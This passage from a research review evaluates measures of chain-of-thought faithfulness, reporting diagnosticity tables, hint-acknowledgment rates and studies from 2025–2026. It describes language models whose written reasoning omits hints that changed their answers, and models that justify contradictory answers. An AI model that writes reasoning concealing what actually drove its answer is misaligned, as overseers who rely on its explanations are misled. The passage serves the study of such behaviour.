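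One way to test a measure of faithfulness is to edit a model in two ways that lead to the same answer for different reasons. Suppose one edited model treats Rihanna as a researcher and another treats her as a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer. For the first model, "Rihanna is a researcher" is a faithful explanation and "Rihanna is a lawyer" is not, so a good measure should score the researcher explanation higher.

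They built four tasks on this principle:

- Fact-checking uses questions like the one about Rihanna.
- In the analogy task, the model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___". One version can use the fact that both cities are capitals. The other has been told of different capitals for some countries, and can rely only on each city being in its country.
- In object counting, the model counts the fruits among *countertop*, *grape* and *kiwifruit*. An edited version that treats the countertop as a fruit and the grape as furniture also reaches two.
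- Multi-hop reasoning uses questions that need several facts, one of which differs between the versions. For example, Genghis Khan has either seven or eleven children, and both numbers exceed Julius Caesar's three.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The table gives the diagnosticity of six measures, with the result for Qwen first in each cell and Gemma second. A seventh measure, word insertion, scored zero on every task with both models. CC-SHAP compares the input words that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation. It appears twice because it applies both to explanations written after the answer and to reasoning written before it. Simulatability measures whether an explanation helps another model predict the answer.

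| Measure | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
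| Dots | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |

A measure that assigned random numbers would score about 0.5, and no measure reliably beat this on every task with both models. Paraphrasing came closest, with eight scores slightly above 0.5, but chance could explain three of them. The results also depend heavily on the model. In fact-checking, the dots test ranked the faithful explanation higher in 82% of pairs with Qwen but 28% with Gemma, which means that with Gemma it usually ranked the wrong explanation higher. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that truncated explanations may be out-of-distribution inputs, in which case early answering partly measures how a model handles incomplete text.

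The scores near zero come from ties, as they did for Chan and colleagues' top-token flip. Word insertion and simulatability assign each explanation a label such as faithful or unfaithful, so the two explanations in a pair usually get the same label, which counts as a failure. Labelling each explanation by coin toss would succeed only a quarter of the time. The low scores therefore mean that these two measures rarely distinguished the explanations, not that they ranked the wrong one higher.

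Continuous scores avoid most ties. Suppose that cutting the faithful explanation short lowers a model's confidence in "no" from 0.95 to 0.88, and cutting the unfaithful one short lowers it to 0.92. Neither cut changes the answer, so a measure that only checks whether the answer changed gives a tie. A continuous measure gives drops of 0.07 and 0.03, and so scores the faithful explanation higher. On fact-checking with Qwen, switching to a continuous measure raised the early answering score from 0.030 to 0.752.

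Much of that improvement comes from breaking ties, because breaking them at random would bring the score to around 0.5. Only a score above 0.5 is evidence that the size of the drop is informative. On object counting, continuous scoring raised the score for early answering from 0.082 to 0.468, which is no better than random.

The edits also have weaknesses. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava placed the new fact in the prompt, with an instruction to use it, rather than altering the models' parameters. To check whether this worked, they tested whether each edited model predicted the wording of the faithful explanation better than that of the unfaithful one. It nearly always did in fact-checking, but less than half the time in the analogy task. The "faithful" explanations in the analogy task may therefore not be faithful, so CC-SHAP's score of 0.939 for Gemma is hard to interpret.

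They also repeated three of the tasks on Qwen with MEMIT, a method that does change parameters. In fact-checking, the early answering score fell from 0.752 to 0.484 and the dots test score from 0.824 to 0.459. They report a correlation of 0.91 between the two editing methods' results on this task and conclude that the choice of method makes little difference. But the correlation depends on word insertion and simulatability, which score near zero under both methods. Without them, the correlation is about −0.4.

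The explanations were also artificial, because the researchers wrote them to state the edited fact. Explanations that the models wrote themselves often did not mention it. With model-written explanations, early answering scored 0.504 on fact-checking. As Qwen models grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the score for paraphrasing rose from 0.741 to 0.936 on object counting but fell from 0.711 to 0.396 on analogies. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust the measures, but its ranking of them may not hold elsewhere.

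### Is an omitted hint unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argued that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness, since a short text cannot report everything that influenced an answer. They reproduced the usual result with three small models, where at least 80% of the reasoning texts did not acknowledge a hint that had changed the answer. But many of the same texts were faithful by other measures. For example, making one Llama model unlearn a reasoning step changed its answer in at least half of the cases they could test.

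They then sampled up to 128 reasoning texts per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ texts would acknowledge the hint. With the professor hint, this chance approached 90% for a Gemma model at $k = 16$. They interpreted the rise as a sign of incompleteness. The chance stayed low for all three models when the hint was hidden in the prompt's formatting code or in black squares beside the correct options.

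The rise is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model acknowledges a hint in 8 of 128 texts (6%), a random set of 16 of them has a 67% chance of containing at least one acknowledgment. Whenever some but not all texts acknowledge the hint, this chance increases with the size of the set, but a user normally sees only one text.

Their other experiment is more informative. Let $c$ be the reasoning a model writes for a question $x$ without a hint, $c_h$ the reasoning it writes with one, and $p_h$ the probability it gives to the hinted answer. The influence that passes through the reasoning is:

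$$p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)$$

Both terms use the question without the hint, so any difference must come from the reasoning. With the professor hint, the difference was statistically significant for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning never acknowledged the hint. The reasoning therefore affected the answer rather than only justifying it afterward, but a reader would not learn from it that the professor's opinion had mattered.

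Zaman and Srivastava found similar patterns in Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model trained to write long working before it answers. Their results depend on another model's judgement of whether a text acknowledged the hint. Only 36% of the acknowledgments that model reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Their conclusions stayed the same when they restricted the comparison with other measures to texts that contained none of the hint's words.

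### Reasoning models in 2026

The method used to identify acknowledgments of a hint can substantially change how often they are found. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) took 10,276 cases from a companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), in which twelve open-weight reasoning models had switched to a hinted wrong answer, and checked the same texts in three ways. A search for set phrases gave an overall acknowledgment rate of 74.4%. The rate rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models also judged the texts that the search had not flagged. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer, gave a rate of 69.7%. The 74.4% figure is uncertain because the search's rates for the separate types of hint average about 82%.

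The disagreement was largest for hints that appeal to someone's opinion, where the search and panel found acknowledgments in 97.3% of cases and Sonnet in 53.9%. In Young's example, a response mentions a professor's suggestion of B, analyses the problem, and then says the analysis also leads to B. The search counts this as an acknowledgment, but Sonnet doesn't, because the text presents the analysis as the reason for the answer. Young considers both readings defensible. However, the model gave a different answer without the hint, so it is doubtful that it reached B independently.

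The choice of method also changes which model looks most faithful. The search and panel ranked Qwen3.5-27B first of twelve models, while Sonnet ranked it seventh. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 94.8% by one method and 74.8% by the other. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues reported 39% for a different version of DeepSeek-R1, using different prompts. Young had no human labels to show which method was most accurate, and recommends reporting a range from at least two methods.

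In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) left out hint tests for this reason. They asked whether training a model to do better on one faithfulness measure also improves its scores on others, as it should if the measures capture the same property. For each question, they sampled several reasoning texts, scored them by one measure, and trained the model to imitate the best. In some runs, they also trained it to avoid the worst. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

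Training on one of Lanham and colleagues' four tests improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other. If the measures were unrelated, half would be expected to improve. Training on the unlearning measure improved scores on tests of the written text more reliably, in 24 of 30 cases and 23 of 25. Contextual and parametric faithfulness seem to be related, but a gain on one test is weak evidence of a gain on another. Many of the gains were also small. The largest gain on the unlearning measure from training on a text-based test was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

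*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that all the hint tests plant one known cue and look for one kind of behaviour, so they cannot find influences that nobody thought to plant. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything, by asking models both whether X is greater than Y and whether Y is greater than X. Some frontier models answered yes to both and gave reasons each time. Comparing the two answers reveals the contradiction, but not what led the model to say yes.
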